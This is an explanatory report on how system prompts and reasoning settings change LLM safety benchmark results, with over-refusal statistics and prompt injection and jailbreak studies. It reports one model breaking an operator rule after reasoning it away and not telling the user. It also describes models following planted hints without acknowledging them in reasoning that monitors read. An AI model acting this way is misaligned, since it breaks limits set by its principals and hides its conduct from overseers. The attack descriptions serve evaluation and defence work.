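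Suppose the model in the example refused 5% of safe requests before the safety prompt was added, which gave it a d′ of 2.5 and a c of 0.4. If the prompt raises that rate to 11%, d′ is still 2.5 and c falls to about 0, so the prompt has only moved the threshold for refusing. If the rate stays at 5%, d′ rises to 2.9, so the model has become better at separating safe requests from unsafe ones.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, ran this analysis on 13 models. They wrote eight families of system prompts, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or offering safe alternatives. Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts named the priority, explicit ones specified when to apply it, and the clearest also gave instructions for doubtful cases. With three wordings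 at each level, there were 72 prompts, and the models were also tested without a system prompt. Ten open-weight models responded to 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. Three proprietary models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded to far fewer.

The table gives each effect size as partial eta squared, which is the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

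| Factor | Effect on criterion (c) | Effect on discriminability (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | .942 | .914 |
| Prompt family | .286 | .080 |
| Clarity of the prompt | .188 | .014 (not significant) |

System prompts mostly changed how willing the models were to refuse. Average c, which is lower when models refuse more readily, fell from 0.553 under the "answer" prompts to 0.302 under the "refuse" prompts, and it fell for all 13 models. At a typical d′ of 2.37, this shift raises the refusal rate from about 74% to 81% for unsafe requests and from about 4% to 7% for safe ones. Clearer instructions also lowered c, from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

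Changing the model made far more difference than changing the system prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest d′, 4.08, and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs had the lowest, 0.98. If both had the average criterion, Gemini would refuse 95% of unsafe requests and under 1% of safe ones, while the Llama model would refuse 52% of unsafe requests and 18% of safe ones. Some of this spread comes from including small and old models. A comparison limited to current frontier models would probably find less variation in d′ and a relatively larger effect from the prompt.

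The ranking of the frontier models is weak. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested them on only 28 to 30 requests for this analysis, and only 8 of the 28 requests that all 13 models answered were unsafe. With so few unsafe requests, a model that always answered one of them would have its d′ lowered by about 1.3, more than the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 (d′ = 2.88). The main result is more reliable. Prompt family and clarity still affected c more than d′ when Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on only the ten open-weight models, and again on the 28 shared requests.

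The analysis also counted only refusals as hits. A model that answers an unsafe request with a safe alternative, as many newer models do, scores a miss, the same as a model that gives dangerous help. Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly below Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, possibly in part because of this rule. The proprietary models ran at low reasoning effort. The analysis also left out empty responses where the provider had blocked the request, so it covers the models without some of their safeguards.

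The grader was another weak point. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the 13 tested, sorted each response into one of six categories without seeing the request. Gupta and Tanwisuth compared its final labels with one person's on 105 responses and found 69% agreement. The grader matched the person on 18 of the 21 responses that the person labeled refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 that the person labeled safe help.

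The statistical model also assumes that a prompt has the same effect on every model, and treats any deviation as unexplained variation. A prompt that improved one model's judgement and worsened another's would therefore show little effect on d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the direction of the differences in d′ between prompt families varied from model to model. Their result rules out a large improvement shared across models, but some prompts may still help particular models.

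Developers can also shift the criterion by updating a model. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the same formulas to AI agents, counting a hit when an agent declines a task it should decline. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, c rose from 0.49 to 0.76 while d′ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32), so the newer model was more inclined to act but about as good at telling which tasks to decline. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also more inclined to act than GPT-5.4, but it was better at telling the tasks apart, with d′ up from 1.37 to 1.78. Models from the same company tended to have similar criteria, near neutral for Anthropic's and high for Google's.

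A ranking by refusal rate does not distinguish refusals of dangerous questions from refusals of benign ones. In the main test by Weidener and colleagues, models' refusal rates on identical questions ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. They also calculated Youden's J, the share of dangerous questions refused minus the share of benign questions refused. Grok 4.20, from xAI, had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than earlier Opus models, but its J was 65% lower because the extra refusals were of benign questions.

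### The Opus 5 single-message tests

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 allow the same calculation for a real product prompt. The company sent single harmful and benign requests to each model on the API, first with no system prompt and then with a near-final version of the claude.ai prompt. The table adds d′ and c to the published rates. The calculation is rough because it counts every harmless response as a refusal, although some are safe answers.

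| Model | API: harmless / over-refusal | API: d′ | API: c | claude.ai: harmless / over-refusal | claude.ai: d′ | claude.ai: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% / 0.09% | 4.91 | 0.66 | 98.54% / 0.47% | 4.78 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% / 0.59% | 4.35 | 0.34 | 99.20% / 1.54% | 4.57 | −0.12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% / 0.01% | 5.59 | 0.92 | 98.51% / 0.49% | 4.76 | 0.21 |
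| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% / 0.35% | 4.65 | 0.37 | 98.79% / 0.55% | 4.80 | 0.14 |

For Opus 5 on the API, z(96.34%) is 1.79 and z(0.09%) is −3.12. Their difference, d′, is 4.91, and minus half their sum, c, is 0.66. On claude.ai the two z-values are 2.18 and −2.60, so d′ is 4.78 and c is 0.21. The model was much more willing to refuse on claude.ai, and the small drop in d′ is barely larger than its margin of error.

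On claude.ai, c fell for all four models, by 0.23 to 0.72, while d′ rose for two and fell for two. Much of the claude.ai prompt's benefit in this test therefore seems to come from extra caution, as expected from Gupta and Tanwisuth's results.

Opus 4.8 has the highest harmless response rate on the API, but Sonnet 5 has the highest on claude.ai. Sonnet 5 leads there despite having the lowest d′ on both surfaces, because it is the only model on claude.ai with a negative c, which also explains its high over-refusal rate. Opus 5 is last on the API but within the margin of error of Fable 5 on claude.ai. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's low API score mainly to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that gave more practical detail than harm reduction called for, and says the claude.ai system prompt partly corrects this.

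This means the calculation can mislead. If a prompt gets a model to leave out a dose or a target weight from an otherwise helpful answer, the harmless response rate rises without any refusals. The formulas would then give a lower threshold and better judgement, even though the model may have sorted the requests exactly as before and only changed what it wrote.

Very low rates also make d′ unstable. Fable 5's over-refusal rate on the API is 0.01%, with a margin of 0.01 points, and at 0.02% its d′ would be 5.4 instead of 5.6. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored 97.09% and 0.03% on the API. Those scores are close enough to Fable 5's to be a repeat of the same test, but they give a d′ of 5.3.

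These values are not comparable with Gupta and Tanwisuth's 2.88 for Opus 5.5, because the requests and the definition of a hit both differ. The two columns differ in more than the system prompt, because the API figures for Opus 5, like its child safety scores, include runs without thinking.

A more cautious system prompt cannot improve a harmless response rate that is already at its maximum, but it can increase over-refusal. In the single-message child safety tests, Opus 5 scored 100% on both the API and claude.ai, and its over-refusal rate hardly changed. Sonnet 5 scored 99.95% on the API and 99.89% on claude.ai, while its over-refusal rate rose from 0.63% to 1.35%. In the self-harm tests, which had slightly more room for improvement, Opus 5's harmless response rate rose from 99.28% to 100% and its over-refusal rate from 0.09% to 0.45%. Scores in conversations of many messages have much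 more room to rise, and the claude.ai prompt changes them more.

### When the prompt decides the size of a gap

Most scores on chat tests with clear-cut requests are near 100%, which limits how much a system prompt can change them, but tests of agents are harder. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated jobs in fields such as finance, law and school administration, with tools that could read confidential records. A simulated user then asked for data that the model should not fetch, usually with a jailbreak such as a claim to be a senior official. A run counted as safe only if the model never attempted a forbidden tool call.

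Every model ran under three prompts that differed only in their closing lines. The neutral prompt added nothing. The safety prompt added instructions to check that an action is authorised and to explain a refusal when a request seems to break privacy rules. The tool-encouraging prompt added instructions to call all relevant tools before answering. Each figure in the table is the share of safe runs out of about 750.

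| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 58 points higher than GPT-5.2 under the tool-encouraging prompt, 49 points higher under the neutral one and 22 points higher under the safety prompt. It ranks first under all three, while GPT-5.2 ranks third, second or fifth out of six depending on the prompt. If each developer had published one score under a prompt of its own choosing, the gap could have been as small as 1 point (74% against 73%) or as large as 79 (95% against 16%).

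Claude's safe rate moves by 21 points across the prompts and GPT-5.2's by 57. Cartagena and Teixeira take this to suggest that training accounts for most of Claude's safety, while much of GPT-5.2's depends on the prompt. Part of the contrast comes from the scale, because a score that starts at 80% can rise by at most 20 points. The standardised effect size they report, Cohen's h, allows for this. It is 0.62 for Claude and 1.23 for GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 is still more sensitive, but by a factor of two instead of nearly three. DeepSeek's effect size is also 0.62, which makes it as steady as Claude by this measure, although its safe rate was far lower.

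A bigger problem is that a model can pass this test by making no tool calls, because the test counts any such run as safe. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore also calculated how often each model used no tools, and how often it was safe when it did use them.

| | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: runs with no tool call | 74% | 93% | 66% |
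| GPT-5.2: runs with no tool call | 22% | 67% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: safe when it used a tool | 24% | 33% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2: safe when it used a tool | 11% | 15% | 14% |

Claude's lead under the neutral prompt shrinks from 49 points to 13 when only runs that used a tool are counted. GPT-5.2 also no longer looks unusually sensitive to the system prompt, because its safe rate in those runs varies by only 4 points across the three prompts, compared with 9 for Claude. Claude's 33% comes from only about 50 runs, however. For both models, the prompts mainly changed whether the model used tools.

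The claim that Claude's safety is trained in therefore holds for its decision whether to use tools. Even when the prompt pressed the models to use tools, Claude called none in two-thirds of runs, compared with 2% for GPT-5.2. Not using tools is usually the right response to a request for forbidden data, so the 13-point figure understates Claude's advantage. The figure also compares different sets of runs, because Claude used tools in about a quarter of its runs and GPT-5.2 in over three-quarters. But the evidence doesn't show that Claude judges requests better once it has started work.

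The test also doesn't show whether Claude could tell forbidden tool calls from legitimate ones or was just reluctant to use tools. Cartagena and Teixeira included legitimate tasks as a check, and Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 of them. But the check didn't count tasks left undone, so a model that never used a tool would also pass. In signal detection terms, the test measures hits but not false alarms, so it can't separate sensitivity (d′) from response bias (c).

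### A prompt that did improve judgement

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a system prompt doing more than raising caution. Fu and colleagues split harmful requests into incomplete pieces, scattered the pieces through long documents, and asked a neutral question that could only be answered by combining them. Models that reliably refused the same requests when stated openly often missed them in this form. Fu and colleagues then added a system prompt telling models to consider whether the combined information could be harmful. In the hardest condition for GPT-4.1, the share of safe responses rose from 13% to 67%.

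| Model | Safe responses without / with the prompt | Over-refusals without / with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% / 76% | 3.3% / 1.7% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% / 97% | 4.7% / 11.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% / 99% | 2.3% / 13.3% |

Averaged over all conditions, GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-4.1 was 58 points without the prompt and 23 with it. Over-refusals on a separate set of sensitive but benign requests rose sharply for two models and fell slightly for GPT-4.1.

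If safe responses are treated as refusals, as in the Opus 5 calculation, d′ rises from about 1.0 to 2.8 for GPT-4.1, 2.1 to 3.1 for GPT-oss-20b and 2.8 to 3.4 for GPT-5.2. These numbers are even rougher than the Opus 5 ones. Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful request, and as an over-refusal only if it completely refused a benign one, so partial answers count toward neither rate. The benign requests may also have been easier to recognise than the scattered ones.

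Even so, the gains are large, plausibly because Fu and colleagues' prompt told the models to consider what the pieces amounted to, a step they had often skipped. Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts, by contrast, changed the model's priorities when the request was already clear. A prompt may improve judgement when it directs a model to information it had overlooked, and otherwise mostly move the threshold. More reasoning also helped the models in these tests, perhaps for the same reason.

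### Is one prompt for every model fair?

Giving every model the same system prompt seems the obvious way to match settings, and it makes good practical sense. A hospital that has written a prompt for its assistant and is choosing between two models needs to know how each behaves under that prompt, not under the model developer's.

The objection to giving every model the same prompt is that it may affect them differently. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, five of the six models became less safe when the prompt encouraged tool use. DeepSeek V3.2 became safer, going from 21% to 50%, because it called fewer tools, though nobody knows why. A tester who had used only that prompt would have ranked DeepSeek second instead of last. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results were more consistent, with every model more willing to refuse under "refuse" prompts than under "answer" prompts. A shared prompt usually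 pushes models in the same direction but by very different amounts, and testers can't measure those differences with a single prompt.

Developers also train a model with particular prompts in mind, or write the prompt to compensate for the model's faults, as Anthropic did for Opus 5. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which the training software inserts a system message listing what the model should refuse. A separate test in ordinary chat, without the message, is needed to tell whether training made the model safer in general or only when the message is present. Testing a model trained this way with a shared prompt that is worded differently could penalise it, even if its users always have the original prompt.

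Defenders of a shared prompt can reply that a model's dependence on its developer's prompt is a real weakness. Companies write their own prompts, and a model that is safe only under its developer's wording will be less safe in their products. This argument is strong for models sold through an API but weak for consumer apps, where the developer controls the prompt and the user can't remove it.

Running each model under its own developer's prompt has the opposite problem. It compares what the developers ship, but the gap between the models then partly reflects how well each prompt was written. Swapping the prompts would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model, though a prompt written for one product may refer to tools and features that the other model lacks. Even the right prompt may not be enough to recreate a product. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot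 Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that varying the API's system prompt, reasoning setting and sampling controls to imitate chatbots did not reliably remove the difference in accuracy between the API and the chatbots.

A shared safety prompt also helps with some risks and not with others. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, using scenarios written by clinicians. Each chatbot was tested with and without a prompt that gave the user's age, asked for a focus on safety, and discouraged emotional dependence on the chatbot. The prompt lowered the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and the failure rate for emotional dependence, which it mentions, from 54% to 15%. But with or without the prompt, the chatbots failed 52% of the time when a teenager only hinted at suicide, and about three-quarters of the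 time when self-harm came up. If a test replaced developers' own prompts with the shared one, a developer whose prompt covers those situations would get no credit for it.

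## Reasoning settings

A system prompt or a dedicated setting can change how much a model thinks before it answers. While it thinks, the model writes intermediate steps in reasoning tokens, which developers often hide from the user but bill as output. Turning thinking on can raise or lower a safety score by more than 10 percentage points.

### Switches, budgets and effort levels

Developers give users up to three ways to control a model's thinking. A switch turns thinking on or off, a token budget limits its length, and an effort level, such as "low" or "high", sets roughly how much the model thinks.

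Researchers can impose a reasoning budget on an open model themselves. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* with a method called budget forcing. When the reasoning reached the limit, their software ended it and prompted the model for its final answer. When the model stopped too early, the software added the word "Wait" so that it kept reasoning.

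OpenAI and Anthropic now steer users towards effort levels. OpenAI lists seven (none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max), and each model accepts only some of them. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none", so outside testers can't use that setting to run it without thinking. Defaults also differ between models within one company. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, GPT-5.1 defaults to "none", earlier models default to "medium", and GPT-5 Pro supports only "high". A tester who kept the defaults would have run GPT-5.1 with no reasoning and its predecessor with medium reasoning.

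Anthropic's two latest Opus models have the same problem. On the API, most Anthropic models default to "high", but Opus 5.5 defaults to "medium", according to the company's developer guide *Steering thinking*. The effort setting is also only soft guidance. The model decides for each request whether to think, and no level guarantees that it will. It tends to think less as a conversation gets longer. In agent tasks, it can skip thinking when it only has to process the result of a tool call, even at the highest levels. A developer can also raise or lower the amount of thinking with a sentence in the system prompt, so a test that swaps system prompts may change the reasoning too.

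*Adaptive thinking*, Amazon's guide to running Claude on AWS, describes "high" as the default and as a level at which Claude always thinks. Either the two services behave differently or one of the descriptions is imprecise. A tester can find out by checking the thinking token count returned with each response.

Thinking also counts toward the output limit. OpenAI recommends that new users reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer combined, because a model that reaches the limit while still thinking returns no visible text. A harness might then score the empty reply as safe on a harmful request and as a refusal on a legitimate one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used a 1,024-token limit, which would leave very little room for a model that reasons at length.

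### Why "high" is not a common unit

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, six of which have adjustable effort. For those six, they recorded how much the reasoning lengthened when they raised the setting.

| Model | Settings tested | Change in average reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
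| GPT-OSS-120B | low, medium, high | about 6 times longer from medium to high |
| Inkling | 0.70 and 0.99 on a continuous scale | at most 2.7 times longer |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high, max | at most 1.5 times longer |
| GLM 5.2 | high, max | almost none |

"High" is the top setting for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but the lower of the two tested settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In every test condition, GPT-OSS-120B wrote longer reasoning at "high" than DeepSeek V4 Pro did. GLM 5.2's reasoning was nearly the same length at both settings.

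Hosting companies also set their own defaults. Tinfoil, which serves open models, runs Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 at "max" reasoning unless the customer chooses otherwise. A comparison at default settings could therefore test one model at its maximum and another at "medium".

The labels also cover different things. Anthropic's effort setting controls how many tokens the model spends on its whole response, including the answer. Opus 5 lost points on harmful requests mainly by giving too much practical detail, so a lower effort level might raise its harmless response rate just by shortening its answers, though nobody seems to have tested this.

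### How thinking can help and how it can hurt

In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues described what a model needs to resist an attack in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*. The model must tell instructions from data, there must be rules for it to follow, and it must know those rules and apply them to the case in front of it. They argue that more thinking helps a model apply rules but can't make up for rules that are missing or vague.

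One of their transcripts shows this. The model had to multiply 66 by 53 and ignore a marked passage containing many similar problems, all answered "42". In its reasoning, the model considered whether to follow the pattern, recalled that it had to ignore the passage, and answered 3,498.

Thinking can also lead a model to break a rule. Anthropic found a case while monitoring its own staff's use of Opus 5. The system prompt prohibited fetching web pages with command-line tools. In its reasoning, the model first called the rule unambiguous, then argued that taking it literally would be absurd. It fetched the page anyway and didn't tell the user. The transcript doesn't show whether the model would have obeyed the rule without thinking. Anthropic saw attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

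Internal measurements suggest that some models become less inclined to refuse late in their reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to estimate how close a model was to refusing at each point in its reasoning. The estimate fell sharply at the end in models that did badly on safety tests, but held steady or rose in better-aligned models such as Phi and Qwen3-thinking. Cutting the reasoning short made some of the poorly aligned models refuse more often. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined the reasoning sentence by sentence, because a model may decide to refuse at any point in it.

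Reasoning also makes a model more competent, including at following an attacker's instructions. In one of Zaremba and colleagues' arithmetic tests, the attacker wanted the right answer multiplied by seven. With very little thinking, the model couldn't do the calculation, so the attack failed. The attack's success rate rose with a little more thinking, then fell towards zero with a lot more. *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (Nolan, 2025) reports that some attacks exploit long reasoning itself.

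### OpenAI's early test of more thinking

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoning models that are now long out of date. They varied the amount of thinking and the attacker's resources, such as the length of the attack or the number of attempts, and measured how often the attack worked. They did not train the models against the attacks.

Most of the tasks had clear rules. In the arithmetic tasks, the attacker tried to make the model answer "42", add one to the right answer or multiply it by seven. In a web task, the attacker planted instructions in a page the model had to read, trying to make it output a particular word. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, more thinking usually reduced the attacker's success rate towards zero.

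More thinking also helped against 35 known jailbreaks combined with 60 requests that broke OpenAI's policies. The safety score averaged only the worst 10% of responses to each request, as if the attacker knew which jailbreaks would work best, and it rose almost steadily with more thinking.

The benefit of more thinking mostly disappeared when an AI attacker could rewrite the harmful requests freely. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent and asked for information that the model's policies allowed. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the test provides little evidence for or against a benefit from thinking. However, real harmful requests are often ambiguous, so the results on unambiguous arithmetic tasks may overstate what users would gain.

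Forty human red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking without knowing which level they faced. They searched for 20 successful attacks at each level, then tried each attack at the other four.

| Level of thinking | Average attempts per successful attack | Implied success rate per attempt | Success rate of attacks found at other levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 9.1% | 36% |
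| 2 | 16.8 | 6.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6.3% | 20% |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 4.4% | 19% |

The implied success rate (one divided by the average number of attempts) roughly halved between the lowest level and the highest. With only 20 successes at each level, the averages have a standard error of about a fifth of their value, so levels 2 to 4 are indistinguishable. In the right-hand column, the lowest level faced attacks that had already beaten higher levels, while the highest level faced attacks that had beaten only lower ones, so some of the decline could come from that difference.

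Extra reasoning didn't always help. At every reasoning setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the longest reasoning than in typical runs. In those long runs, the model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. A higher setting can be safer on average even though unusually long reasoning in a given run is a warning sign.

### What later studies added

Wu and colleagues noted that OpenAI's study gave little detail about how it increased its models' thinking. They tested the same idea on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using thinking budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. In the prompt injection test, the models read a document containing an unrelated instruction. QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, ignored the instruction in about 35% of cases at first, rising to about 75% as the budget grew. The prompts told the models not to follow instructions in the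 document, so extra thinking gave them more time to apply an explicit rule. In a test of whether models would reveal a secret in their prompt, the share of cases in which QwQ-32B kept the secret rose from about 60% to 80%.

Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of plainly harmful requests whether its reasoning budget was 100 tokens or 16,000. A developer could therefore report a large safety gain from reasoning, or none, depending on which test it chose.

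The results reversed when Wu and colleagues graded the reasoning instead of the answer. For a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, the share of prompt injection cases with clean reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning budget grew. Longer reasoning is more likely to include something harmful, just as an attacker who makes more attempts is more likely to succeed. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Some of the cases counted as unclean may be harmless, such as when a model repeats a planted instruction while deciding to ignore it, and Wu and colleagues caution that a bad passage in the reasoning isn't necessarily a practical risk. But some open models show their reasoning to users, so tests of those models have to specify whether the reasoning counts as part of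 the answer.

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared separate models instead of changing a setting. It tested 35 kinds of attack on three pairs of models, each made up of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model. On average, attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.53% of the time against the others.

That average depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Role-play jailbreaks made up 17 of the 35 kinds, while two of the seven attack categories had only one kind each. Giving every category equal weight reverses the result, with attack success rates of about 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others. Reasoning models were much better at resisting requests for malicious web code (4.4% against 33.1%) and much worse at resisting strings appended to the prompt (29.9% against 7.7%). The results for appended strings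 also differed by model family. Their success rate was higher for the reasoning model in the DeepSeek pair (47.4% against 0%) and lower for the reasoning model in the Llama pair (0% against 23.1%).

The paired models also differ in more than reasoning. The Llama pair consists of a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta and a 49-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. Differences in their results therefore combine the effects of reasoning, size and training, and can't show what a user would gain by turning thinking on.

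Gema and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing effort levels only within each model, because the range of levels differs so much between models. They planted a hint about the user's preferences, for example about politics, in either the user's message or material returned by a tool. They then measured how often the model followed the hint in its answer without stating in its reasoning that it had decided to. Someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning would miss those cases.

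Raising GPT-OSS-120B from medium to high effort cut this rate by 4.9 to 11.7 points across the four test conditions. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change between high and max effort, and Inkling improved clearly in only one condition. GPT-OSS followed the hints about as often at high effort, but its reasoning acknowledged using them more often. Some of this gain may come from the grading, because longer reasoning gave the AI judge more text in which to find an acknowledgement.

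A chart of tokens against safety for all the models would have suggested the opposite, that shorter reasoning makes models safer. At their lower settings, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling reasoned for fewer tokens than GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, yet they had lower rates of unacknowledged influence at every level. Those differences could come from the models' size or training, or from the judge.

### Thinking on and off in the prompt injection tests

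Anthropic's July tests of Opus 5 show that the effect of reasoning settings can change direction within one model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded without safeguards and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

| Model | Coding, thinking off | Coding, thinking on | Computer use, thinking off | Computer use, thinking on | Browser, thinking off | Browser, thinking on |
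|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 17.44% (38/40) | 7.03% (23/40) | 6.21% (9/14) | 7.14% (7/14) | 17.8% (60/129) | 31.5% (81/129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.29% (6/40) | 0.31% (7/40) | 6.04% (7/14) | 2.25% (4/14) | 1.01% (7/129) | 0.93% (9/129) |
| Opus 5 | 0.41% (8/40) | 0.56% (13/40) | 0.39% (1/14) | 0.54% (1/14) | 4.30% (15/129) | 3.70% (11/129) |

Thinking cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 by more than half in coding and nearly doubled it in the browser. Both changes also appear in the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack, so a few unusual scenarios probably don't explain them. In computer use, thinking slightly raised the share of attacks that succeeded but lowered the number of scenarios in which any did.

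For Sonnet 5, thinking made a difference only in computer use, where the success rate fell from 6.04% to 2.25%, or about 106 fewer successes in 2,800 attempts. Each scenario had 200 attempts, so a single scenario could account for the whole change. For Opus 5, the differences were small in all three tests.

The reasoning setting also changes comparisons between models. In computer use, attacks succeeded about three times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5 with thinking on, but almost equally often with thinking off. With safeguards, Opus 4.8's results in coding and computer use still changed in the same direction, while auto mode made the browser results identical.

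Anthropic doesn't explain why thinking helped Opus 4.8 in one test and hurt it in another. There are several possible reasons:

- A coding task may give the model a clear goal against which to check a strange instruction. A web page may offer a more plausible story, and thinking gives the model more time to be persuaded by it.
- The browser test counted an attack only when the model successfully carried out the planted instruction. Thinking may have made Opus 4.8 better at doing so, as in OpenAI's arithmetic test.
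- The attackers developed their attacks against earlier models. If those models had thinking on in the browser and off in coding, the attacks might work best against the same setting.

These explanations are guesses, and more than one could be true. Reading the model's reasoning in the successful browser attacks would help test whether it was persuaded. Attacks developed separately against each setting would test the explanation about earlier models.

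The label "with thinking" is also vague. The results tables give no effort level, and the model may have skipped thinking on some requests. According to Anthropic's guide, this can happen when the model is only processing a tool result, which is where a prompt injection arrives. So even in runs with thinking on, Opus 4.8 may sometimes have read the attack without thinking.

### How averaging can create or hide a gap

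For its tests of harmful requests on the API, Anthropic averages the results with thinking on and off when a model offers both. When a model offers only thinking, Anthropic reports that setting alone. An invented example shows the problem:

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98% | 90% | 94% |
| Y | 96% | not offered | 96% |

Model Y appears to lead by 2 points, but with thinking on for both, X leads by 2. If X had scored 100% with thinking and 92% without, the published scores would have tied at 96% and hidden a 4-point difference. In general,

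published gap = gap with thinking on − ½ × (X's score with thinking on − X's score with thinking off)

In the browser test with thinking on, attacks succeeded 1.8 percentage points more often against Opus 4.8 than against Mythos 5, which can't run without it. Averaging Opus 4.8's results with thinking on and off would lower its attack success rate from 31.5% to about 24.7%, making it seem 5 points more robust than Mythos 5. Anthropic published the two settings separately in this test.

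On a test of 112 malicious computer tasks, Opus 4.8 refused 81.70% on average across thinking on and off, and Mythos 5 refused 85.71% with thinking on. Opus 4.8's separate results for each setting were not published. If it refused about 8 points more often with thinking on than off, the two models would be about level at that setting. The prompt injection results show that swings of that size can happen, though on a different kind of test.

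An average can also make an improvement look broader than it is. Opus 5 treated opposing political views more evenly than Opus 4.8, with the largest gain on the API. Anthropic reports that most of this came from runs with thinking off. Claude.ai users wouldn't get that part of the improvement, because Opus 5 always has thinking on there.

Anthropic's table for a separate test of demographic bias is harder to interpret. The company says it ran the test with thinking off, but the results include Mythos 5, which appears elsewhere in the card only with thinking on.

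Averaging the scores with thinking on and off is useful because companies that build on the API can use either setting, and reporting only the thinking score would hide a weakness from those that turn thinking off. But a plain average describes customers who split their requests evenly between the two settings. If only 5% of requests to the invented model X had thinking off, its average weighted by usage would be 97.6%, not 94%. Reporting the two scores in separate columns would serve both kinds of customer without assuming any split.

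### Matching reasoning across developers

A tester who wants to compare models from different companies has several ways to match their reasoning.

| Match by | What the tester does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Runs every model at, for example, "high" | The same word covers different amounts of thinking |
| Tokens | Picks levels at which the models use similar numbers of reasoning tokens | Models divide text into tokens differently and use them differently |
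| Cost | Picks levels at which each task costs about the same | A price cut changes the match even if the models stay the same |
| Best setting | Runs each model at the level where it scores best | Rewards lucky results and may use a level few people choose |
| Full sweep | Runs each model at every level | Expensive |

Matching reasoning settings by label is the easiest method and the least informative, because companies define labels such as "high" differently. It is still useful to a customer who plans to select "high" on whichever model they buy, since it compares the settings that customer would use.

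Tokens are a better measure of effort, and both OpenAI and Anthropic report how many reasoning tokens each response used. Effort levels don't set an exact number of tokens, so testers have to run a pilot and choose the levels with the closest token counts. The pilot should use ordinary tasks because an attack can change how long a model reasons. A model that recognises a harmful request at once may refuse after very little reasoning, and matching tokens on the attacks would then penalise it for recognising them quickly. OpenAI's pro mode complicates matching because it does extra model work for each answer, separately from the effort level.

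Companies comparing products often care about cost. Suppose model A charges $10 per million reasoning tokens and model B charges $2.50. Two cents buys 2,000 reasoning tokens from A and 8,000 from B. If B's price halves, two cents buys 16,000 tokens from B, and its safety score at that budget may change even though the model hasn't.

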